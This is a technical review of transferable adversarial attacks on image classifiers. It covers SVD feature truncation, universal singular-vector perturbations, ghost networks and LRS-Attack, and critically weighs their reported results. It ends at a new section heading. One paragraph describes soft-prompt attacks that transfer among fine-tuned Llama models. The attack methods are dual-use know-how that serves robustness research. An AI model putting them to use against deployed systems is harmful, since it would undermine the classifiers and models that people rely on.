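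If the loss is roughly linear, a perturbation succeeds when its cosine with the gradient is at least some threshold $\alpha$. The squared cosines between one vector and any set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\alpha^2$ orthogonal perturbations can succeed. The researchers proved that this number, rounded down, can be reached as long as it doesn't exceed the number of pixels.

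For two fully connected networks, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 directions that fooled the surrogate, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. For two convolutional networks, the averages were 15.18 and 2.24. These are all small compared with the 784 input dimensions. But they argue that because two large subspaces are more likely to overlap, a *larger* adversarial subspace favours transfer, which is nearly the opposite of the intuition behind truncation.

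The count also doesn't measure rank. Suppose a linear classifier's decision boundary is at distance 1 from the image. If perturbations can have length up to 5, one needs a cosine of only 0.2 with the gradient to succeed, so up to 25 orthogonal perturbations can succeed. Each works only because it has a component along the gradient, the one direction that affects the classifier's output. The count also depends heavily on the length limit, and a limit of 10 would allow 100 such perturbations. Two networks could therefore share a single gradient direction and still have an average of 25 transferable directions.

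Another of their experiments is better evidence of a shared direction. They took the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, and shifted each digit towards the other class along the line between the averages. This perturbation requires no surrogate. A shift of length 4 lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier from 98.2% to 39%, a quadratic one from 99.3% to 51%, a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43% and a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%. The shared direction clearly comes from the data, but the convolutional network, the type closest to modern surrogates, depends on it least.

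Networks can all be vulnerable without sharing such directions. Tramèr and colleagues gave two central pixels opposite signs in images of a 3 and equal signs in images of a 7. A quadratic classifier can classify perfectly with this pattern, but a linear one can't use it. Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two classifiers. Afterwards, a small perturbation could still fool each classifier, but the perturbation that fooled one didn't fool the other. The example is artificial, but it shows that transfer depends on which features the models learn to use.

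### The pixel changes that disturb a layer most

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, came closer to the idea of attacking through a leading direction. They looked for the single perturbation that changes a hidden layer's features most across a batch of images. If $J_i(x)$ is the Jacobian of the network up to layer $i$, the problem is

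$$\max_{\varepsilon}\ \sum_{x\in\text{batch}}\|J_i(x)\,\varepsilon\|_q^q \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|\varepsilon\|_p=L .$$

With $p=q=2$, the solution is the leading right singular vector of the matrix formed by stacking all the Jacobians vertically. The researchers used $p=\infty$, which limits the largest pixel change, and mostly $q=10$, which gives extra weight to the features that change most. For one layer of VGG-19 and a batch of 64 images, the stacked matrix would take up about 30 terabytes. To avoid building it, they used a power method, which starts with a random perturbation and repeatedly multiplies it by the Jacobian and its transpose, rescaling after each round.

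With 64 images and a limit of 10 per pixel, the best perturbation for each network fooled VGG-19 on 60% of images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. The one built for VGG-19 also fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet-50 on 47%, more than the perturbations built for those networks. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that networks of every design learn to detect edges, and that edge-like noise therefore disrupts them all. This fits their finding that layers close to the input tended to give stronger perturbations.

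This is decent evidence that a leading singular direction can transfer, but the direction comes from a Jacobian, not a feature matrix. The Jacobian's leading direction is the pixel change that changes the features most, whereas the leading component of a feature matrix is the largest part of the features. For every photograph, a layer might produce a large component that hardly changes when the pixels do. Truncation would keep that component even though Khrulkov and Oseledets' method would ignore it.

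A larger singular value didn't reliably make a better attack either. In VGG-19, a singular value of 785 at an early pooling layer corresponded to a fooling rate of 60%, while a value of 3,064 at a later layer corresponded to 52%. Layers differ in scale, so one wouldn't expect singular values to match fooling rates perfectly.

*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) adds a truncation step to this method. After each round of the power method, the attack sets all but the largest entries of the perturbation to zero, until the perturbation changes only 5% of the pixels. Because the attack truncates pixels rather than singular components, it doesn't test feature truncation.

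The sparse perturbations transferred far better than the dense ones in most cases. For example, a sparse perturbation built on Inception-v3 fooled ResNet-101 on 98% of images, compared with 27% for the dense version. But the comparison is uneven, because the sparse attack could change a pixel by the full range of values, while the dense attack could change it by at most 10 out of 255.

Their results also suggest that the target matters more than any direction it shares with the surrogate. Sparse perturbations from the eight other networks fooled ResNet-101 at least 76% of the time and EfficientNet-B3 at most 15% of the time. The perturbation built on EfficientNet-B3 fooled that network 15% of the time and ResNet-101 77% of the time. If transfer came mainly from a match between two networks, a perturbation should work best on the network it was built for. ResNet-101 may just be very sensitive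 to scattered, extreme pixels, which an experimenter could check by placing equally strong pixels at random.

### Low-rank perturbations and cheaper queries

Liu and colleagues make the most recent case for low-rank structure. Their proof about the smallest perturbation extends to iterative attacks, because every gradient of the loss is also a combination of the Jacobian's rows. But the Jacobian changes with the image, so ten steps on ImageNet could involve ten different 1,000-dimensional spaces, together spanning up to 10,000 dimensions even before the sign operation.

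In their experiments, the singular values of an image's colour channels changed even less on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, than on ImageNet, with about 80% of the relative changes near zero. These changes don't quite measure the perturbation's rank, since a perturbation can rotate an image's singular vectors without changing any singular value.

The researchers also rebuilt perturbations from only the top 20% of their singular components, and the median length rose from 2.27 to 2.44. Truncation alone can only shorten a perturbation, so they presumably enlarged the truncated versions until the attacks worked again. If so, attacks that use a fifth of the components need only slightly longer perturbations.

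The practical benefit was in attacks that query the target. An attacker who sees only the target's predicted label has to estimate the gradient by trying many random changes, and needs fewer tries if those changes already point in useful directions. Liu and colleagues computed gradients on a separate network, DenseNet-121, and used them to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a smaller code and then reconstructs the input with a decoder. The attacker draws random codes, and the decoder turns them into pixel changes.

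HopSkipJump, a standard query attack, needed about 10,000 queries to reduce the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on bird photographs to 66% at a fixed perturbation limit. The version with the autoencoder needed fewer than 1,000. When both attacks used all their queries, the autoencoder reduced the median perturbation length from 2.64 to 0.82. The reduction was smaller for a vision transformer on ImageNet (from 1.63 to 1.07) and for a classifier of car models (from 2.94 to 2.51).

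Something learned from one network evidently helps against another, even when the training gradients come from photographs of faces. Against a bird classifier trained from scratch, the median length was about 0.76 with face gradients and about 0.60 with ImageNet gradients, compared with 1.81 for the plain attack.

But the useful structure may not be a linear subspace, which is what an SVD would find. When Liu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with PCA, keeping about 9,000 components, the attack performed about as well as the plain version. This result doesn't support the idea that keeping the top singular directions is enough, but it is a weak test of whether a few directions suffice, because 9,000 components can hold almost everything in gradients from 9,000 images. Part of the autoencoder's advantage may also come from its convolutional decoder, which tends to produce smooth patterns.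 An untrained decoder would have been a useful control.

Even if every adversarial perturbation had low rank, it wouldn't follow that low-rank features are enough to find it. Take the earlier example of a large component that the score barely uses, and suppose that the attacker can change only one number, $t$:

$$X(t)=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1+t\end{pmatrix}, \qquad s(X)=0.1\,X_{11}+5\,X_{22}.$$

The space of perturbations has only one dimension. The full gradient with respect to $t$ is 5, so the attacker can see that lowering $t$ lowers the score. But $t$ affects only the trailing component, which rank-1 truncation removes, so the gradient through the truncated features is zero and the attacker can't find the only available direction. A perturbation's rank describes its structure in pixel space, and the layers between the pixels and the features can map it to any component of the feature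 matrix, large or small.

### Can a direction in one model's features mean anything to another?

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, studied attacks that change a model's features directly instead of its input pixels. They argue that these attacks generally don't transfer because each model has its own coordinates for its internal representation, while attacks on the input can transfer because models trained on similar data compute similar functions.

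They prove this for a simple case. Let one network compute $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a representation with $H$ numbers and $w$ is a vector of weights. A second network uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^Tw$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. $Q$ and $Q^{-1}$ cancel, so both networks give the same output for every image, and any change to the pixels changes both outputs equally. But adding the same vector $\delta$ to both representations can change the outputs by completely different amounts, $w\cdot\delta$ in the first network and $w\cdot(Q\delta)$ in the second.

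If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection, the best attack on the first network is as likely to push the second network's output the right way as the wrong way, so the average harm is zero. The typical size of the effect is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times the original harm. For $H=768$ this is 2.9%, and the chance that even 20% of the harm transfers is less than one in two million.

To test the idea, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed and all reached about 95% accuracy. They then built a single perturbation to make up to seven of the networks at once classify 20 images of one class as another chosen class. Perturbations added to the pixels worked nearly as well on the unused networks as on the attacked ones. Perturbations added to the activations of a hidden layer worked on the attacked networks but transferred much less,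 at every layer they tried. Those added at the first layer transferred best, perhaps because the networks' representations have diverged least there. Raising the perturbation limit or attacking more networks together did not improve transfer.

They also attacked language models with soft prompts, which are lists of vectors that the attacker inserts directly instead of text. These prompts rarely transferred between independently developed models, but they often transferred among 13 versions of one Llama model fine-tuned on different datasets. The average cosine between representations of the same text was above 0.9 for any two of those versions and below 0.05 for independent models.

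A different measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment (CKA), didn't separate the two groups so cleanly. CKA compares how two models arrange a set of inputs relative to one another, ignoring rotations. It was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions, but some independent pairs also reached 0.99. The theory would predict this overlap, because two models can arrange their inputs in the same way without having common coordinates for an attacker to use.

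All this rules out copying a direction from one model's features into another's. It doesn't rule out feature truncation, which uses the surrogate's features only to choose a change to the pixels. In fact, truncation copes well with the rotations in Gupta and colleagues' theory. If an orthogonal matrix $Q$ mixes the channels of a feature matrix $X$, and the next layer undoes the mixing, then

$$T_k(Q^{-1}X)=Q^{-1}\,T_k(X).$$

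Truncation keeps the same singular values and spatial maps, and the attack produces exactly the same adversarial image. This does not generally hold for an invertible $Q$, and it fails for the channel rescaling described earlier.

In the theory, pixel attacks transfer perfectly because both networks compute the same function. Real networks compute similar functions because they learn the same task, but truncation replaces the surrogate's trained function with one that has not been trained on the task. The new function may be closer to the target's if truncation removes what is specific to the surrogate, but it may also be further from it.

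Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation and that their similarity measures are heuristic. Another problem is that a limit of, say, 0.5 means something different for pixels than for activations. Still, the contrast in transfer is large, and it appears in networks that share an architecture and training data.

### The case for small components

In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) applied PCA to a set of clean images and ranked the components by how much the images vary along them. They then wrote both clean and adversarial images as combinations of these components and divided each coefficient by the component's standard deviation. For adversarial images, the scaled coefficients of the lowest-ranked components varied unusually widely.

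This made a very good detector. Its score is the probability that an adversarial image gets a higher value than a clean one, so guessing would score 50%. For one-step attacks, it scored 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. For iterative attacks, it scored 100%, 92.8% and 92.4% respectively. When the attack had to keep the coefficients within a normal range, it failed on every MNIST digit and on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images.

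Dividing by the standard deviation makes even a tiny change along the last components look enormous, because clean images hardly vary there. On MNIST, every one-step adversarial image was more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. A perturbation spread evenly over all components would also set off the detector, even if the part that fooled the classifier lay entirely in the first ones.

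Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this detector and nine others with a stronger attack and defeated all of them. They traced the MNIST result to the dataset's border pixels, which are almost always blank, so any change there shows up in the last components. On CIFAR-10 the detector wasn't effective. They could also confine the attack to the first $k$ components, which fooled the classifier without setting off the detector. So adversarial perturbations can work without changing the small components of the data, although attacks often change them when nothing prevents it.

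Neither side measured transfer, and both studied components of a whole set of images instead of one image's features, so their results can't settle whether truncation helps. They do show that a network can be vulnerable along both large and small components, so there is no good reason to assume that all the vulnerability is in one or the other.

Another argument is that models share small, fragile patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, which help to predict the class but which a tiny perturbation can reverse. In their best-known experiment, they perturbed training images towards a wrong class and labelled them with that class, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. Networks trained on these images still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the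 perturbations must have contained patterns that are useful on real images. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a similar argument, that perturbing weak features will fool all the classifiers that rely on them.

A non-robust feature can easily be a small component, though it doesn't have to be. Suppose images vary in two ways. The first has a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to the class. The second is close to +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a spread of 0.02 around each value. The second accounts for only about 0.01% of the variance, yet it separates the classes almost perfectly, and a change of little more than 0.1 flips its sign. Learning it would help any network classify these images, so an attack along it would probably transfer. Keeping only the largest component would discard it, whereas some attacks on vision-language models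 deliberately favour trailing directions.

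## Does using the largest component help untargeted attacks?

Weng and colleagues found that using the largest component helps untargeted attacks, as long as the attacker mixes it with the full features. Their attack fooled every unseen model more often than the same attack without the largest component, usually by a few percentage points. The largest component alone did much worse. In other experiments, random changes to a surrogate's features have produced gains of similar size, so it isn't clear that the largest component caused the improvement.

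### How the attack works

At each step, the attacker runs the current image through the surrogate up to a middle layer, which gives the feature matrix $X$. An SVD then gives its leading component, $Z=\sigma_1u_1v_1^T$. The attacker sends $X$ and $Z$ separately through the remaining layers $h$, as if each were the layer's real output, and combines the two sets of logits:

$$z=\beta\,h(X)+(1-\beta)\,h(Z).$$

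Weng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, so the combined logits are a plain average. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability under the combined logits. The attacker computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels through both paths, then uses it in an ordinary attack such as MI-FGSM to update the image.

Let $p$ be the class probabilities computed from $z$, let $e_y$ be the vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and let $r=p-e_y$. In the notation used earlier for the gradient through a truncation, the attack follows

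$$J_g^T\Big(\beta\,J_h(X)^Tr\;+\;(1-\beta)\,DT_1(X)\big[J_h(Z)^Tr\big]\Big).$$

The first term is the usual gradient, except that $r$ now depends on both paths. It can point in any direction in feature space, while the second term lies in the small set of dimensions that involve the leading component. So this attack keeps the trailing directions and gives extra weight to changes in the leading component. The two paths don't necessarily contribute equally at $\beta=0.5$, since the path with the larger gradient will determine more of the signs.

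### Why the leading component looked promising

One motive for using the largest component came from *Eigen-CAM* (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020), a method for drawing heat maps. It projects the features of a network's last convolutional layer onto their first singular vector, which gives $X^Tu_1=\sigma_1v_1$, the spatial map of the largest component. The method uses no gradients or class labels, so the map shows where the layer responds most strongly, whatever class the network predicts.

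This map often covers the main object because it roughly shows overall activity and is brightest where many channels are active at once. It does so because the feature matrix has no negative entries in a network such as Inception-v3, where each block ends with a ReLU. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the matrix's leading singular vectors can then be chosen without negative entries too. The other spatial maps are orthogonal to the leading one, so they generally mix positive and negative values and show how the channels differ from place to place.

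Bany Muhammad and Yeasin used the maps to draw boxes around objects in 50,000 ImageNet photographs. With VGG-16, 47.67% of the boxes were wrong, compared with 55.22% for the best of five other methods. With ResNet-101, 55.26% were wrong, compared with 48.34% for an older method called CAM. The comparison isn't quite even, because the other methods' scores cover only correctly classified images. An error rate of about half is high for a method that Weng and colleagues describe as locating objects "robustly and reliably".

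Bany Muhammad and Yeasin also attacked VGG-16 with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction. In the two examples they show, the Eigen-CAM map hardly changed, and they inferred that adversarial noise mainly affects the fully connected layers near the output. This weakens the case for attacking the leading component, because if the prediction can change while the leading map stays the same, something else must cause the change. But ordinary attacks may neglect the leading component, in which case an attack that changes it has more to gain. Two images with very small perturbations are too little evidence to decide whether attacking the leading component helps.

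The other motive came from domain adaptation, where a network trained on one kind of image has to work on another. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability vs. Discriminability*, found that the eigenvectors with the largest singular values dominate the transfer of features between the two kinds of image. But an attacker needs transfer between networks rather than datasets. They also applied SVD to the features of a whole batch of images, whereas the attack applies it to the features of one image.

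Chen and colleagues recommend penalising the largest singular values during training, because the other eigenvectors contain much of the structure that separates the classes. An untargeted attack has to disrupt that structure. *Catastrophic Forgetting Meets Negative Transfer* is closer to the attackers' intuition. It penalises the *smallest* singular values when fine-tuning a network for a new task, on the grounds that those components don't transfer.

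### Results on unseen models

Weng and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, one per class, with a perturbation limit of 16 and ten attack steps. They built attacks on four surrogates and tested each set of adversarial images on the other three, and on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

They added the leading component to five base attacks: MI-FGSM; DI-FGSM, which randomly resizes and pads the image; S²I-FGSM, which uses 20 versions of the image with altered frequencies; SI-NI-FGSM, which uses five copies at different brightness levels; and VT-MI-FGSM, which corrects the gradient using 20 nearby images. The table gives the mean success rate (%) on the five unseen models without and with the leading component.

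| Base attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 45.4 → 49.9 | 47.9 → 50.7 | 50.8 → 59.1 | 64.4 → 69.0 |
| DI-FGSM | 38.2 → 42.5 | 36.3 → 40.3 | 44.2 → 50.1 | 64.6 → 68.7 |
| S²I-FGSM | 55.9 → 63.4 | 56.4 → 61.7 | 64.4 → 68.5 | 75.0 → 77.9 |
| SI-NI-FGSM | 72.2 → 75.7 | 77.9 → 79.9 | 80.9 → 85.6 | 82.2 → 84.5 |
| VT-MI-FGSM | 67.3 → 74.5 | 68.9 → 74.3 | 72.6 → 81.5 | 79.0 → 83.8 |

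Success rose in all 100 combinations of base attack, surrogate and unseen model, by about 4.9 points on average. The averages reported by Weng and colleagues slightly understate the gain because they include the surrogate, where nearly every attack already succeeds. For MI-FGSM with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the reported average gain is 3.7 points, compared with 4.5 on unseen models alone.

The extra success doesn't seem to come from more visible perturbations. For MI-FGSM, a standard measure of similarity between the clean and adversarial images (1 means identical) was 0.8336 without the leading component and 0.8332 with it. But all six target networks belong to the Inception and ResNet families, so the table can't show whether the gain extends to vision transformers.

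Weng and colleagues also tested ten defences, using stronger combinations of base attacks. The average success rate rose by 1.4 to 9.2 points for every surrogate and every combination. Across the 200 individual comparisons, the success rate rose in 196 and fell in four.

The largest fall, from 62.2% to 57.5%, was against R&P, a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it. The images were built on Inception-v3 with Admix-TI-DIM, a base attack that blends in parts of other images, resizes the result at random and smooths the gradient. The fall could be a recording error, because the leading component helped the same attack against the nine other defences and helped against R&P in every other test. Any such error was made before the average was calculated, since the published average of 70.9% is correct only if the 57.5% is included.

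The other three falls were between 0.3 and 1.5 points, all against NRP, a network designed to remove perturbations before classification. In Weng and colleagues' code, the classifier behind NRP is an adversarially trained Inception-v3. Three of the other defences are also adversarially trained Inception-v3 models. When Inception-v3 is the surrogate, success against these defences shows transfer to differently trained weights, but not to a different architecture.

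The SVD attack also compared well with FIA and NAA, which estimate how important each intermediate feature is to the surrogate's prediction and then try to disrupt the important ones. From Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, FIA succeeded on 83.2% of images, NAA on 85.0% and the SVD attack on 87.8%. The differences were larger on one adversarially trained model, where the success rates were 36.1%, 50.5% and 61.2%, respectively. NAA was slightly better in two cases with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. FIA and NAA optimise a different loss from the SVD attack, so these results support the SVD attack as a whole but can't isolate the effect of the leading component.

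### Linear CKA before and after the attack

To explain the improvement, Weng and colleagues measured the similarity of features with the linear form of CKA. For $n$ images, let $P$ and $Q$ contain the features from two layers, with one row per image and the average of each column subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(P,Q)=\frac{\|Q^TP\|_F^2}{\|P^TP\|_F\,\|Q^TQ\|_F}=\frac{\langle PP^T,\;QQ^T\rangle}{\|PP^T\|_F\,\|QQ^T\|_F}.$$

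The matrix $PP^T$ contains the inner product of the features for every pair of images. CKA is the cosine between two such matrices, so it ignores rotations and overall scale. If each layer produces a single number for each image, CKA is the squared correlation between the two layers' outputs.

Weng and colleagues first compared clean images with their adversarial versions inside Inception-v3. A lower value means that the attack changed the features more.

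| Layer | Ordinary attack | With leading component |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2d_4a (early) | 0.928 | 0.925 |
| Mixed_5d | 0.718 | 0.690 |
| Mixed_6e | 0.614 | 0.470 |
| Mixed_7c | 0.277 | 0.212 |
| Final pooling | 0.128 | 0.114 |
| Class scores | 0.089 | 0.073 |

The largest difference is at Mixed_6e, the layer where the attack applies the SVD. This is good evidence that the attack disturbs that layer more, but greater damage to the surrogate doesn't imply better transfer, as the comparison of FGSM with I-FGSM showed.

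They then compared the surrogate with two target models. CKA between the class scores of Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 was 0.441 on clean images, 0.218 on ordinary adversarial images and 0.245 on those built with the leading component. For VGG-16, the values were 0.320, 0.179 and 0.190. Weng and colleagues conclude that the attack improves transfer by making the surrogate's and target's representations more alike.

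But clean images give the highest similarity and fool the models least, so higher similarity doesn't generally go with more transfer. The small rise in similarity could also be an effect of better transfer rather than its cause, because two models that make the same mistakes tend to arrange the images similarly. CKA also weights each pair of components by the product of their squared singular values. This favors the directions in which images vary most, so CKA could miss a small component that matters a great deal to the classifier.

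### What happens when the settings change

The ablations, which change one part of the attack at a time, bear more directly on the compression hypothesis. When Weng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0, so that the attack used only the leading component, it transferred much worse than at any other setting, including $\beta=1$, which is the ordinary attack. Transfer was best at around $\beta=0.5$ for all five unseen models.

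This counts against the strong version of the hypothesis, in which the leading component contains the information that networks share and the rest is specific to the surrogate. If that were true, attacks guided by the leading component alone should transfer better. The hypothesis may still be right, because the later layers were not trained on rank-1 features and may process them badly even if those features contain the right information. Retraining the later layers on rank-1 features before the attack would test this.

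Weng and colleagues also varied the number of components, $k$, while still mixing in the full features. Transfer was clearly better with $k=1$ than with no truncated path, but started to decline once $k$ exceeded 2. From about $k=5$, success fluctuated around a fixed level. They attribute this to the truncated features becoming closer to the original ones.

If they are right, dropping every component after the fifth makes almost no difference to transfer. For Inception-v3, that is up to 284 of the 289 components, including the very small ones that supposedly cause overfitting. The gain seems to come from weakening roughly the second to fifth components, which are large by comparison. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that truncation works by removing many small components that encode details specific to the surrogate. However, the full features still make up half of the mixture, which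 would dilute any benefit from removing those components.

The choice of layer also matters. Of the four layers tested in each of two surrogates, Mixed_6e worked best in Inception-v3 and the third stage worked best in ResNet-152. Weng and colleagues argue that earlier layers contain too little information about what is in the image. They say that features at the last convolutional layer generalise less well, and that the leading component there is already close to the full matrix, so adding it changes little.

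The attack does poorly at the last layer, where the two paths carry nearly the same features, and it stops helping for the same reason when $k$ is large. Both results suggest that the attack depends on having a second path that differs from the first. If it worked because the leading component locates the object, we would expect it to do well at the last layer, since Eigen-CAM takes its maps from there.

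### Would any second path do?

Attackers often improve transfer by building each adversarial example on an ensemble of several networks. Weng and colleagues' attack uses only one trained network, but it averages the logits from two versions of that network. The leading component may therefore help because it makes the second version different, and another change might work equally well.

Averaging the full path's gradient with that of a worse path can still align it better with the target's gradient. For example, suppose the target's gradient has length 1, and each path's gradient is the target's plus an error at right angles to it. If the error has length 2 in the full path and 3 in the truncated path, their cosines with the target are $1/\sqrt{1+4}=0.447$ and $1/\sqrt{1+9}=0.316$. If the two errors are also at right angles to each other, averaging the gradients gives an error of length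 $\sqrt{4+9}/2\approx1.80$ and a cosine of $0.485$.

The mixture does better than either path alone, even though the truncated path is the worse of the two. Weng and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied $\beta$, and the calculation does not depend on which component the second path keeps. In a real network, the benefit would probably be smaller because both paths share the early layers, so their errors would overlap.

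Li, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, tested a similar idea by making altered copies of a surrogate without further training. For Inception-v3 and Inception-v4, they set a small, randomly chosen share of activations throughout the network to zero. For networks with skip connections, which carry a block's input past the block, they multiplied each connection by a random number near 1. They chose the strength of these changes so that the copies lost about 10% in accuracy.

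These are the mean success rates on unseen models with MI-FGSM, in percent, for the same four surrogate architectures that Weng and colleagues used.

| Surrogate | Original network | One altered copy | Ten copies, one per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 17.6 |
| Inception-v4 | 18.4 | 7.2 | 22.4 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 20.0 | 15.2 | 26.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.6 | 17.9 | 38.0 |

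Adversarial examples made on one altered copy of a model transfer worse than those made on the original, but using ten altered copies in turn makes them transfer better with the same amount of computation. The gains range from 3.9 to 8.4 points, compared with 2.8 to 8.3 points from adding the leading component to MI-FGSM. The experiments aren't directly comparable, since Li and colleagues used a perturbation limit of 8 and included three adversarially trained targets. Still, they obtained these gains without choosing any particular direction in the features.

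In a second experiment, with the usual 1,000 images and a limit of 16, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) added fresh random noise to one intermediate layer at each step (*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation*). With MI-FGSM, this raised the mean success rate on seven unseen models from 55.6% to 61.6% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and from 57.7% to 67.5% with DenseNet-121. The gain was only 2.8 points with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They tuned the noise for each surrogate, and the noisy features replaced the clean ones instead of forming a second path.

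Large random changes can help in late layers too. *Diversifying the High-level Features for better Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2023) replaces randomly chosen late-layer features with the average feature and mixes in features from the clean image. Averaged over three surrogates, this raised the success rate of MI-FGSM from 52.6% to 74.7% on DenseNet-121 and from 23.0% to 35.2% on a vision transformer. In a separate test, ResNet-101 still classified 60.0% of images correctly with half of the features masked in roughly the last sixth of its layers. A network can evidently lose much of a late layer's output and remain a usable surrogate, so a truncated path could be useful even if the leading component isn't special.

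Random changes also help in targeted attacks. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) applied the method of Li and colleagues to a ResNet-50 surrogate. The targeted success rate rose from 74.9% to 85.9% on DenseNet-121 and from 10.9% to 24.9% on Inception-v3.

But the gain from the leading component may not be only an ensemble effect. In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues found that switching on a network's built-in dropout layers, which also remove random features, didn't improve transfer. The number of copies also matters. When Li and colleagues averaged three fixed copies of a ResNet-50, the MI-FGSM success rate was 37.2%, the same as for the original network. Weng and colleagues get their gain from one fixed alteration, although they keep the unaltered network as the other path.

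Their gains are also largest with VT-MI-FGSM, which already uses gradients from 20 nearby images. The average gain is 6.6 points, compared with 5.0 for plain MI-FGSM. If the second path only smoothed out noise in the gradient, we might expect it to help VT-MI-FGSM less than MI-FGSM. This evidence is only suggestive, because changing the image and changing the network may correct different errors.

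Weng and colleagues vary the layer, the mixing weight and the number of components, but they always keep the largest ones. They don't test a second path with some other alteration. The journal version, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Logits Mixup With Dominant Decomposed Feature* (2024), has the same motivation and method, and its abstract mentions no test with a random component or a random mask.

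A fair control would keep the surrogate, layer, base attack and $\beta=0.5$ the same and replace only $Z$. One version would use a randomly chosen singular component, scaled up to the size of the leading one. Another would mask random entries of $X$ until the change was as large as $\|X-Z\|_F$. Each version should be tested with a single random choice kept throughout and with a new choice at every step, because the leading component stays fairly stable while Li and colleagues' copies change.

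### Adding a sparse part

In *Low-Rank and Sparsity Are All You Need*, Pu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier SVD attacks overlook differences between layers because they work at one layer and follow one gradient path. Their LRS-Attack splits the features at several layers into a low-rank part, meant to capture the image's overall content, and a sparse (mostly zero) part, meant to capture local details that separate classes.

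A common way to write such a split is

$$\min_{L,S}\ \|X-L-S\|_F^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \mathrm{rank}(L)\le k \ \text{ and at most } m \text{ nonzero entries in } S.$$

This can differ a lot from an SVD truncation, as a small example shows:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&2\\2&2&2\\2&2&8\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&2&2\\2&2&2\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix}}_{L}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&6\end{pmatrix}}_{S}, \qquad \sigma_1u_1v_1^T\approx\begin{pmatrix}1&1&2.73\\1&1&2.73\\2.73&2.73&7.46\end{pmatrix}.$$

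The split separates the even background from the single strong entry, but the leading SVD component mixes them. It keeps most of the strong entry, spreads some of it along the last row and column, and halves the background elsewhere. A large local detail can therefore end up in the leading component, so truncation doesn't reliably separate global content from local detail.

Pu and colleagues alternate between updating the sparse part $S$ and the low-rank part $L$. With $L$ fixed, the sparse step keeps the large entries of $X-L$ and sets the rest to zero (hard thresholding). With $S$ fixed, the low-rank step approximates $X-S$ by a product of two thin matrices, while penalizing large entries in both. The solver updates these two matrices in turn, which avoids a full SVD, and it starts from an existing estimate (a warm start).

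In the example, suppose the threshold keeps one entry, the low-rank step has no penalty and $L$ starts at zero. The first sparse step removes the whole 8, leaving a 0 in that corner, which the first low-rank step estimates as 1.15. Repeating both steps gives 1.58, then 1.78, and the estimate approaches the correct value of 2. A good starting point would make most of these rounds unnecessary.

LRS-Attack uses the sparse part in shallow layers, both parts in middle layers and the low-rank part in deep layers. It then combines the logits from the altered features with those from the full ones, much as Weng and colleagues do. This choice of layers partly agrees with the earlier ablations, which found little benefit from low-rank features in early layers. It is less clear why low-rank features should help in deep layers, since the last convolutional layer worked poorly for Weng and colleagues.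 Pu and colleagues may use deep layers somewhat before the last one, or a rank higher than 1.

Pu and colleagues built attacks on three convolutional networks (Inception-v3, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and three vision transformers (ViT-B, DeiT-B and CaiT-S). They report that LRS-Attack transferred better than the leading existing methods to both kinds of target and against defences. This extends the approach beyond the convolutional networks in the earlier tests, but it is weaker evidence for low-rank features in particular, because LRS-Attack adds a sparse part, more layers and more sets of logits all at once. Several altered paths should also produce a stronger ensemble effect than one.

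The sparse part is also hard to reconcile with the idea that everything outside the leading component harms transfer. If a sparse matrix has $m$ nonzero entries, all in different rows and columns, its rank is $m$, and rank-1 truncation keeps only the largest entry. If the other entries help an attack transfer, truncation alone discards useful information. One could test this by replacing the sparse part with the same number of randomly chosen entries and keeping the rest of LRS-Attack unchanged.

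## Why does removing the largest component help targeted attacks?

Removing the largest component helps targeted attacks only slightly. In the targeted attack of Weng and colleagues, the attacker removes this component from the features of other, clean images and blends the rest into the features of the image under attack. This raised mean success by 0.8 points with one surrogate and 2 points with another, compared with blending in the complete clean features. The attacked image keeps all its own components, so the result doesn't directly contradict the one for untargeted attacks.

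### Mixing in clean features

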